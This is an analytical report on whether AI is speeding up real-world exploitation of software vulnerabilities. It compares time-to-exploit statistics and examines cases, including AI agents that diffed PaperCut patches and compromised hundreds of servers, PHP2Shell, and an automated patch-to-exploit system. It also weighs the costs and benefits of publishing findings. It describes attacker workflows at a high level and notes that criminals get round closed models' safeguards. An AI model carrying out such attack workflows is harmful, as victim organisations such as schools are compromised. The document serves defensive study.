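Laboratory tests can show that a model turns some patches into exploits within hours, but finding out whether attackers have become faster requires records of real attacks. Security companies use the term time-to-exploit for several different measurements, so the two best-known figures can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. By one measure, attackers in 2025 exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch came out. By another, the median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days after the vulnerability became public.

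### Why the statistics disagree

The average of minus seven days comes from Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns. Mandiant measures from the release of a patch to the first known attack, so an attack before the patch counts as a negative number. Its average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, and has since dropped below zero.

Attackers can't work out an exploit from an unreleased patch. Zero-days make the average time from patch to exploitation negative, and a few can outweigh many N-days. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, but the median is ten.

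Roughly three quarters of the exploited vulnerabilities that Google's investigators saw in 2025 were zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, puts the 2025 total at 127 exploited vulnerabilities, with an average of eight zero-days a month, or about 96 over the year. With so many zero-days in the sample, the mean time from patch to exploitation is a poor measure of how long people have to install a patch. It could even rise while the N-day problem got worse. If AI helped attackers exploit many more flaws three days after the patch, each one would add a small positive number and pull the negative average up towards zero.

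VulnCheck's figures cover a wider group of vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the 495 that the company added to its KEV catalogue between January and June. The median time from publication of the CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%.

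The median of 80 days is a poor guide to how long defenders usually have, because it falls between two very different groups of vulnerabilities. For 191 of the 495 vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the first evidence of exploitation came before publication or within a month after it. For 148, it came more than a year after publication, and 55 of those had been public for over four years.

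Garrity's two results suggest that attackers have started to use some N-days sooner. About 21% of the vulnerabilities in 2025 had their first known exploitation between day 1 and day 120, compared with nearly 27% between day 1 and day 80 in the first half of 2026. So a larger share fell into a shorter period, even though the share of apparent zero-days went down. Part of this may be due to a change in what VulnCheck catalogued, since the median also falls when fewer old flaws enter the list.

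Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list was five days in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before. CISA's list is much more selective than VulnCheck's. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 catalogued vulnerabilities against its own decoy systems, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A flaw on CISA's list is more likely to be one that many attackers wanted immediately. CISA may also list a flaw days after the first attack.

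| Source | Interval measured | Vulnerabilities included | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack, mean | Exploited flaws its investigators track, including zero-days | About −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation, median | All additions to its catalogue, however old | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication to CISA listing, median | Flaws on CISA's list | 5 days (2025) |

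All three series have fallen, which is better evidence that attackers are moving faster than a fall in any one of them would be. But most of the fall came before AI agents could write exploits for well-protected software. Mandiant's average had dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when the best available model was GPT-4. Specialisation among criminals may have contributed. Rapid7 describes a market in which some criminals only break into networks and sell the access, and they presumably gain from being early. Better detection would also shorten the intervals, even if attackers behaved no differently. VulnCheck's data for early 2026 came from 79 organisations that were each the first to report an attack on some vulnerability, and the first known attack on a flaw is likely to be earlier when more people are watching for one.

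Verizon's annual report on data breaches has the same problem of timing. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches. This was the first time in 19 years that exploitation had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI vulnerability research, although people have cited the result as a sign of AI-assisted hacking. Verizon attributes the result to organisations becoming slower at patching. The figure also measures how often exploitation works rather than how quickly it happens, so it can rise even if attackers are no faster than before.

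### More vulnerabilities, but no flood of attacks

The number of exploited vulnerabilities has so far risen more slowly than the number published. If AI were producing usable exploits for most new vulnerabilities, the two should have risen together. VulnCheck counted 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more known exploited vulnerabilities. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

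Garrity also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. He concluded that the effect of AI so far was "real but modest" and that the warnings were stronger than the evidence supported.

This is good evidence against the claim that every flaw an AI finds will soon be used in an attack, but much weaker evidence about N-day exploitation. Researchers found the 1,061 flaws with AI and reported them, whereas the worry about patches concerns attackers who use AI to exploit flaws, whoever found them. The falling percentage is also limited reassurance, because AI tools have added thousands of published vulnerabilities that attackers may never have wanted, which lowers the percentage without making a hospital any safer. The count of 200 also combines zero-days with flaws that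 attackers first exploited in the month after publication. Since the share of apparent zero-days fell, the number of quickly exploited N-days may have risen without changing the total.

Google's data, which run two months longer, do show such an increase. Markovic reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, more than in all of 2025, and an average of 11 zero-days a month. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly 53 N-days in eight months, compared with about 31 in all of 2025. These numbers are small and based on rounded averages, but the monthly rate seems to have more than doubled. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75.

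Google's researchers agree that N-days account for most of the growth. They say it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public announcements than to look for new flaws. Even with the increase, attackers exploited only one in 431 vulnerabilities published in 2026, so the sceptics are right that there has been no flood. But attackers have always used a small fraction of published flaws, and they could do far more damage by using the same fraction sooner and against more victims.

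### PaperCut

An attack on PaperCut, whose software many schools and offices use to manage printing, is the best-documented case of AI agents turning a patch into a mass attack. The company published an advisory on 27 August 2026 about two flaws that attackers could combine to run their own code on a PaperCut server. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that some attackers had already used the flaws as zero-days. Within a day of the advisory, security researchers had built working exploits with language models.

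GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers by running systems for them to attack, reconstructed what one probably Russian-speaking attacker did next. On the afternoon of 31 August, the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the software from before and after the patch. AI agents compared the two versions, developed exploits and tested them. The attacker also had a small practice network built, with a vulnerable PaperCut server and invented users. Just under four hours after the attacker began, the agents took over a real server in Australia. A little over two hours later, they had domain administrator rights, which gave them control of the accounts and computers across the organisation's network.

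The full campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, probably because such bodies are PaperCut's main customers. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that releases its models' weights, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions on their own models made no difference.

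The four-hour figure is easy to misuse because it covers only the attacker's working time, which began four days after the patch was released. The agents may also have had help from existing exploits, which the attacker searched for online before they started. The operation was not fully automatic, since the system paused at one point for permission to continue. For defenders, the more useful figure is the four to five days between the advisory and the mass attack. An organisation that patched within three days avoided this campaign, though not necessarily the earlier zero-day attacks.

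Attackers had also exploited a flaw within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, when one group attacked remote-access software from BeyondTrust. Five more groups exploited the same flaw within a week. An AI agent had found that flaw for the defenders, but Markovic doesn't report that the attackers used AI. The PaperCut case stands out because so little time passed between the start of work and the attacks on hundreds of organisations. By comparison, the makers of WannaCry launched their attack four weeks after they could download a finished exploit.

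The agents were much less successful after breaking in. They collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations. Defences explain some of the difference, and in at least one case a web firewall stopped the attack before it began. But GreyNoise also found that the attacker did not immediately follow up every break-in. Where the agents did gain full control, it took them between five and 144 minutes. The low number therefore doesn't show that the other organisations would have withstood a determined attempt. Breaking in may simply have become easier than deciding what to do with so many victims.

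GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. The attacker's agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Brazil and South Africa, but still compromised five servers in Brazil and nine in South Africa.

The usual time-to-exploit statistics record only the first known exploitation of each vulnerability. The PaperCut vulnerability therefore counts as a zero-day, and the campaign that hit hundreds of organisations after the patch doesn't affect the average. If AI mainly helps later groups of attackers catch up with the first, the average may hardly change.

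### PHP2Shell

The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell show that attempted attacks can far outnumber successful ones. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the flaws could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked before the maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026.

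Several companies were watching for attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to attract attackers. Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026) reports that Amazon saw the attacks start four days before the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the fixes. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give later starting dates, based on their own decoys. The time-to-exploit for the same two flaws ranges from minus four days to plus seven, depending on which event one counts.

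| Event | Date in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| First attempts that Amazon observed | 17 |
| First request resembling an exploit on OffSeq's decoys | 20, about 16 hours before the fix |
| First related activity that GreyNoise observed | 21, about five hours before the CVE appeared |
| Release of the fixes | 21 |
| Addition to CISA's list | 26 |
| First successful attack that GreyNoise confirmed | 28 |

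The attempts before 21 October can't have come from comparing released versions of PHP, so they are not evidence that AI speeds up patch diffing. They probably came from the leak, or from someone who had found the flaws independently. The attempts after 21 October might be evidence that AI speeds up patch diffing, but most of them failed. Riley put the number of attempts in the millions by 22 October. By 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses but could confirm only two successes, both from a single address and against servers it had deliberately left vulnerable.

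AI seems to have produced many of the exploits that do not work. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that hundreds of supposed PHP exploits appeared within days of the fix. Most of them did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. Both PHP flaws are memory flaws, so this fits the laboratory results, in which models triggered such flaws far more often than they gained control through them. Non-working exploits still take up defenders' time, because someone has to check them and respond to the alarms they set off.

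There were probably some real victims. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers with links to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. GreyNoise's low count doesn't contradict this, since a skilled group with chosen targets has no reason to attack a decoy. But expert attackers could be expected to make a few careful intrusions with or without AI. The predicted mass takeover of websites would have been better evidence of a change, though it had not happened by late October (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

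### Attacks without a person in the loop

By November 2026 Google's threat researchers had seen attackers use a fully automatic system, from finding a flaw to breaking in, against real targets, which they had not yet seen in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the system, which the researchers found on a server its operators had left exposed. The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the vendor had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. It combined several models, some from leading laboratories and some running on the attackers' own machines.

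The same server held data from victims, and the attackers seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or government. According to Otto, Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish.

This is the most direct confirmation that attackers do what Xiao and colleagues tested in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about speed or scale, because neither Otto nor Riley gives a number of victims or the time between a patch and the first attack on it. The targets were also web applications, where a flaw is often easier to exploit than in a browser or an operating system, so they make sense as targets if the attackers want many easy successes. Google noted that such systems leave a lot of traces when they run unsupervised, which makes them easier to detect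 for now.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a less successful campaign. In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking attacker gave an agent, again running on a DeepSeek model, an initial task and apparently left it to work. The agent picked a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, downloaded a public exploit and found 84 systems running the software. Only one was vulnerable, and its settings prevented the attack. The agent then surveyed ten other product families by itself and chose one with about 647,000 installations worldwide. It checked about 40 systems and found three running vulnerable versions, but the exploit required a form that could be used without logging in, and none of the three had one.

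All of the agent's attacks failed, but the person using it also attacked manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems at others. Unit 42 still considered the automatic campaign a serious warning, because only ordinary configuration settings had stopped it. That is fair for the first attempt, but the second shows that a working exploit is not enough when few systems meet its conditions. The agent's real contribution was choosing targets, which Unit 42 estimated would have taken a person hundreds of hours.

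The agent had not developed an exploit from a patch, so the case adds little to the evidence on patch diffing. It is more useful as a comparison with the PaperCut attacks. In May, this agent used public exploits and failed against every target, while in early September agents compromised hundreds of PaperCut servers in two days. Better models may not explain the difference, because the software and the attackers also differed, and PaperCut's flaws may have been much easier to exploit.

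Investigators learned of both the French campaign and the Unit 42 case because a server had been left open. In the Unit 42 case, the agent opened it by accident when sharing the attacker's files. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record, so these cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, and they may make the attackers look clumsier than they generally are.

### What would show that AI is the cause

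The cases show that attackers have used AI to compare patched and unpatched software and exploit N-days, at least once on a large scale, but not that attackers as a whole have become faster. VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's in August, so neither could include the PaperCut campaign in September or the effects of the capable open-weight models released in the autumn. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, about twice the monthly average for the year, but one month doesn't establish a trend, and patches don't make zero-day attacks easier.

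A better statistic would exclude zero-days and measure from when attackers could first see the fix. It would give the number of N-days that attackers had successfully exploited after one day, three days, a week and a month, because an average hides the early cases that matter to someone with a patch to install. The PHP figures show why it should also count successes separately from attempts. It should use the same set of decoys over time, so that better detection isn't mistaken for faster exploitation.

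Even a clear fall in those intervals could have causes other than AI. Researchers could try to separate the causes by comparing vulnerabilities for which somebody published a working exploit on the first day with those for which nobody did. AI saves an attacker little work when a working exploit is already public, but could save weeks when the attacker has to write one. If the intervals shrank mainly for vulnerabilities without a first-day exploit, and did so after capable models became widely available, AI would be the most likely explanation. If they shrank equally for both groups, better-organised criminals or faster scanning would explain the fall just as well.

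For every break-in they examine, investigators could also record whether they looked for signs of AI and whether they found any. Cases involving AI now become news, but nobody counts the ones without it. Counting the separate groups that exploit each flaw, and measuring how soon they follow the first, would show whether AI helps less skilled attackers catch up.

AI companies have their own evidence because they can see what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safety systems had refused some of the attacker's requests and led the company to disable an account it believed was connected to the campaign. These records can show which steps of an attack people want help with. But they cover only users whom a company caught on its own service, and the agents in both the PaperCut and Unit 42 cases used DeepSeek models for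 their main work.

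## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers and defenders can read the same publications, so the case for publishing a finding depends on which side gains more from it. Shevlane and Dafoe published a framework for comparing these gains in 2020, when no AI model could write a serious exploit. Older research on ordinary software flaws provides some numbers, but it concerns the details of individual flaws rather than findings about what a model can do.

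### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it causes. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their answer is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on what they would have known anyway. A criminal group may make the same discovery itself or hear about it from other criminals. It also depends on whether attackers can use what they read, which takes attention, understanding and often further resources. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

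The same considerations apply to defenders, but defenders also need a fix. How much publication helps them also depends on how many people start working on a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. For example, a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, whereas fixing a flaw in a lock's design means replacing the lock on every door that uses it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that publishing is justified because another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned like this, they might all publish something that none of them should. They say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. An AI laboratory therefore can't justify publishing a finding by pointing out that a competitor is about to, but it can still argue that criminals will find out by using the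 models.

### The warning about software security's norms

The paper grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared misuse such as mass-produced fake news. Both sides borrowed their arguments from software security. OpenAI described its plan as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Researchers who published similar models replied that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

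Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying conclusions about publishing software flaws to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because engineers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. But many misuses of AI exploit human habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

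Although engineers can patch the software that AI attacks, each patch removes only one flaw and leaves models able to write exploits for others. The main response to the finding that models can write exploits is for thousands of organisations to change how they test and install updates, which is the kind of slow social change that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

Organisations fix vulnerabilities much faster in some products than in others. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), an analysis of nearly 500 organisations, found that they took about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. A laboratory's publication could therefore easily help people who defend one product and harm people who depend on another.

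### Scores, test methods, exploits and model weights

The answer also depends on what a laboratory publishes.

| Publication | What attackers gain | Whether they would get it anyway | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | A hint about which approach is worth trying | Probably, once they can use a similar model | Change budgets and update schedules, which takes months |
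| Test method | Better results from models they already have | Skilled groups can build their own | Test their own software, if they have the staff |
| Exploit code | A ready-made attack on one flaw | Increasingly, if a patch is public | Check which systems are exposed and write detection rules |
| Model weights | A tool for many flaws that nobody can monitor or withdraw | Only if a comparable model leaks or becomes public | Search for flaws in private and without asking permission |

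Shevlane and Dafoe expected that publishing a scientific insight would help capable groups that had almost reached it themselves, publishing code would help people with less skill, and publishing weights would help those who could not afford to train a model.

The case for publishing a capability score is the strongest, provided that somebody acts on it, because a score doesn't show anyone how to attack anything. The case for publishing a test method is less clear. Software makers can use the method to search their own code, but they could also receive it privately, and publication would especially help criminal groups that can run a model but don't know how to organise the model's work. Releasing weights would help both attackers and defenders the most, and it is the only one of the four kinds of publication that becomes more dangerous with every new flaw.

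Capable models also change which attackers are in the Goldilocks zone. They help unskilled attackers apply a published description, so more of them can use it. They also help attackers work out the same information from a patch, so they need the publication less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Anyone can download that model, so if an exploit for a flaw like these is withheld, an attacker can now make one for about $1,000, which once took weeks of expert work.

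### What research on ordinary vulnerabilities found

The most sceptical study of disclosure came from the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the harm from announcing a flaw with the harm from staying silent. If the finder announces it with a patch, attackers exploit the machines that nobody has patched yet. If the finder stays silent, there may be no attacks at all, but a criminal may find the same flaw and exploit it secretly before it becomes public. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

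*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm,

where *p* is the probability that a criminal finds the flaw independently. If secret exploitation would do half as much harm as public exploitation, for example, *p* has to exceed two thirds.

Rescorla estimated *p* from the May 2003 edition of a US government vulnerability database. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, a criminal would have had a fair chance of finding any particular one, and researchers should have found fewer as a program aged. But the rate of discovery did not clearly decline in any of four operating systems. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, the rate clearly declined only for those from 1999. This suggested that the stock was very large and *p* was low.

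Even if every flaw would eventually be found, harm that happens later counts for less. With future harm discounted at 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal was at least 12% more harmful than discovery by a researcher. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people put into finding flaws, but admitted that the data were poor.

AI changes both sides of this comparison. Many people now run the same few models on the same software, which probably raises *p*, and somebody had already reported some of the flaws that Anthropic's model found. Faster exploit writing raises the public harm after a patch, which makes disclosure less attractive, as Rescorla recognised. He also exempted research on automatic discovery from his conclusion, so his paper gives little reason to avoid searching for flaws with AI. It better supports installing patches automatically,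 because that reduces the harm disclosure causes.

Rescorla's model left out the pressure that disclosure puts on vendors, for which he saw no good evidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. This supports the deadlines that Project Zero and others set, but the benefit applies only while a vendor still has a patch to write.

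Attackers respond to disclosure too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded traffic to 14 decoy computers during nine weeks spread over about a year. They searched the traffic for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities and found attempts on 44. In a comparison that followed each vulnerability over time, publication without a patch was associated with about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, and the release of a patch with a further 0.17.

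The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but only 16 days after when a patch was released at the same time. Patches apparently helped attackers write exploits two decades before AI could write them. Once the researchers allowed for the passage of time, patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a previously secret one caused a spike in attacks that gradually faded. The sample was small, and the decoys recorded attempts rather than damage, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

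Attacks may also end sooner when everybody learns about a flaw at once. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) reported that full disclosure led to attacks but shortened the period in which they occurred. They also found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets than after limited disclosure. A shorter period of attacks does little to help organisations that need months to install a patch.

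The largest numbers on published exploit code come from an analysis commissioned by Kenna Security, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities. The analysis covered almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, and organisations took about ten days longer to fix the flaw. Among vulnerabilities that attackers used, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

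Kenna Security concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, but it overstated its case by claiming to have ruled out every other explanation. Exploit writers and attackers both prefer flaws that are easy to use or affect popular software, so some of the 15-fold difference would exist even if nobody published any code. An earlier report in the series, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks rose five-fold when exploit code came out. This before-and-after comparison is less affected by the problem, although a researcher may publish code because attacks are already increasing.

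These results apply only in part to AI. The studies cover a period when an exploit was much harder to obtain than a description of the flaw. If a model can write the exploit from the description or the patch, withholding the exploit protects people for hours or days at most, and the danger begins when the patch is released. The results still apply to flaws that models can trigger but not exploit.

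### React2Shell

React2Shell shows how much one working exploit could matter as recently as December 2025. The flaw affected React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Davidson (2025), who found the flaw, writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported it to Meta on 29 November and that the patch and announcement followed on 3 December. He did not publish an exploit at first.

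Other people immediately tried to write exploits with AI. VulnCheck, which reviews published exploits by hand, found the first wave almost entirely useless. On the afternoon of 4 December, someone using the name maple3142 published code that worked, and genuine exploit development then increased rapidly. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had accepted 128 exploits and rejected 127. Davidson released his own code several hours after maple3142, so withholding it had given defenders about 30 hours. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on the morning of 5 December.

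Douglas McKee of Rapid7 defended publication in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, even though he reported that attackers had used a public exploit to target more than 50 organisations within hours. He argued that sophisticated attackers write their own exploits anyway, so if nobody publishes one, defenders can't test whether their protections work and only the attackers know how the attack behaves. He thought AI strengthens this argument because security companies can now feed a published exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds. But he also called for researchers to be more disciplined about what they share.

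Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* warned that available exploit code would probably lead to more widespread opportunistic attacks. McKee largely concedes this, accepting that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand. The disagreement is about whether faster detection makes up for the extra attackers. It plausibly does for a company with a security team that can deploy a new detection rule the same day, but a small business running a React website without such a team faces the extra attackers and doesn't get the faster detection.

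Scanners offered a middle course, because they let an administrator check a server without a full exploit. Davidson praised scanners that were very effective at finding unpatched systems. Attackers can also use a scanner to find targets, but they still need a way to break in.

By the time of the PaperCut attacks nine months later, researchers could use language models to build working exploits within a day of the advisory. Someone in Davidson's position now has less reason to withhold an exploit for a flaw that is easy to exploit, because the 30 hours may no longer exist. Defenders also need the publication less, since they can ask a model for the same code.

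### When a warning pays for itself

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-written exploits will cause the same amount of harm every month for 24 months, until better defences end the danger. Suppose also that publishing a capability finding leads some organisations to prepare, which cuts the harm by 5%. Publication would then prevent 1.2 months' worth of harm (5% of 24 months).

Publication may also give attackers the idea earlier. If the harm starts a month sooner as a result, publishing adds about a month's worth of harm. It therefore does more good than harm if it leads attackers to start less than 1.2 months (about 36 days) sooner.

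| Assumption | Reduction in harm | Publishing pays if attackers gain less than |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% over 24 months | 1.2 months |
| Half the harm falls on organisations that cannot patch | 2.5% over 24 months | 0.6 months |
| Most defenders ignore the warning | 1% over 24 months | 0.24 months, about a week |
| All defenders ignore the warning | None | Nothing |
| The danger lasts only six months | 5% over 6 months | 0.3 months |

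The attackers' gain is an average, weighted by the harm each attacker causes. If groups responsible for a tenth of the harm start six months earlier and the rest start no earlier, the average is 0.6 months. Publishing still reduces total harm in the original example, but leaves it unchanged if half the harm falls on organisations that can't patch. Those organisations are worse off in either case, because they are attacked earlier and get no protection. A laboratory that publishes a warning therefore has a reason to help them in other ways.

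When attackers already know about a method, even a very small response from defenders justifies publishing another report on it. Attackers have known about AI exploit writing since April 2026. Findings about unfamiliar methods are riskier to publish because attackers can learn more from them.

### How much time a warning buys

A warning is more useful to defenders if it comes well before attackers have the tools. The best available measure of that interval is how long open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed ones, because nobody can stop attackers from using a model they have downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to seven months for hacking abilities.

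Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks. The lag in general ability was shorter, averaging four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index.

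A laboratory that publishes on the day it releases a closed model therefore gives defenders roughly half a year to prepare. It can give them longer by publishing results from a model it has not yet released. The interval may be shorter for some attacks. Criminals can sometimes get round a closed model's safeguards, and the PaperCut attacker needed only a DeepSeek model, so defenders of easily exploited software had less time than the average lag.

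Half a year's warning is much longer than the 22 days organisations took to fix half their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities, but much shorter than the 900 days they took for SAP and Linux. Organisations that depend on slowly patched software would need to start before the warning arrives, or protect their systems another way.

The illustration also suggests that a short delay need not do much harm. Suppose defenders need the whole half-year to prepare, and a laboratory delays its finding by three months. Defenders are then unprepared for the first three months of danger, so the warning prevents 5% of the harm over 21 months instead of 24. The delay adds 0.15 months' worth of harm, or between four and five days. It would be worthwhile if the laboratory used the time to build safeguards that held attackers back by a week. This assumes that the harm is spread evenly. If attackers do most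 of their damage in the first few months, before defenders adapt, the same delay could remove most of the warning's benefit.

### Whether the 2026 warnings changed behaviour

The 5% in the illustration represents how much organisations change after a warning, which researchers could measure. Governments did respond to the 2026 findings with warnings. AISI wrote that the models announced in April had prompted international warnings. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, told organisations that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats".

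Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Uren agreed, because freely available models were catching up. If that is right, secrecy now has little benefit and the case for warning people is stronger.

The date of the agencies' statement helps to separate the effect of the laboratories' findings from that of attacks. The agencies issued it before the PaperCut campaign in September and PHP2Shell in October, so neither can have prompted it, though earlier attacks such as React2Shell may have contributed. Later decisions are harder to attribute. Project Zero announced its shorter disclosure deadlines in November, when its staff could have been reacting to the laboratories' findings, the autumn's attacks or both.

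An official warning helps only if it leads people to install patches sooner or take vulnerable systems off the internet. Researchers could look for faster patching by repeating Kenna Security's analysis of how long organisations take to fix flaws, comparing patches released before April 2026, between April and August, and after the PaperCut campaign. Faster patching in the middle period would suggest that the findings had an effect, because AI agents had not yet broken into hundreds of organisations at once. If patching sped up only from September, that would suggest that people had waited for real victims before acting.

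If organisations patch faster after a capability finding is published, the timing alone would not show that the finding was the cause, since vendors may have made updates easier to install during the same months. It would be stronger evidence if a hospital or software maker cited the finding as a reason for a new patching policy, especially if its patch times then fell. Verizon had found that organisations were becoming slower at patching, so the first effect of a warning might be that they stop getting slower.

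## Writing and releasing fixes sooner

A software maker still has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, test it and ship it, however much warning it gets. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than any of these steps. Project Glasswing is the best-measured example, because Anthropic publishes how many of its findings in open-source software have reached each stage.

### Where Glasswing's findings wait

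By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and 90.6% of the ones they checked were real. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

The drop from 6,202 to 1,752 reflects a queue, because one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report that a maintainer can act on. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The last drop, from 530 to 75, happened while the flaws were with maintainers. Anthropic said this was partly because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed.

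The later figures weaken that explanation. These counts cover flaws of every severity:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, most would still have no known patch. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic sent them about 21 new reports a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the reports already sent would take almost four years. The real backlog is smaller, because some fixes go unannounced and some reports are wrong.

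In September, Garrity reported that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings, about a tenth, had reached Anthropic's public ledger. For 18 of the findings whose details Anthropic had revealed, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Though few, these cases show that other people find the same flaws while a report waits in the queue, and some of those people could be attackers.

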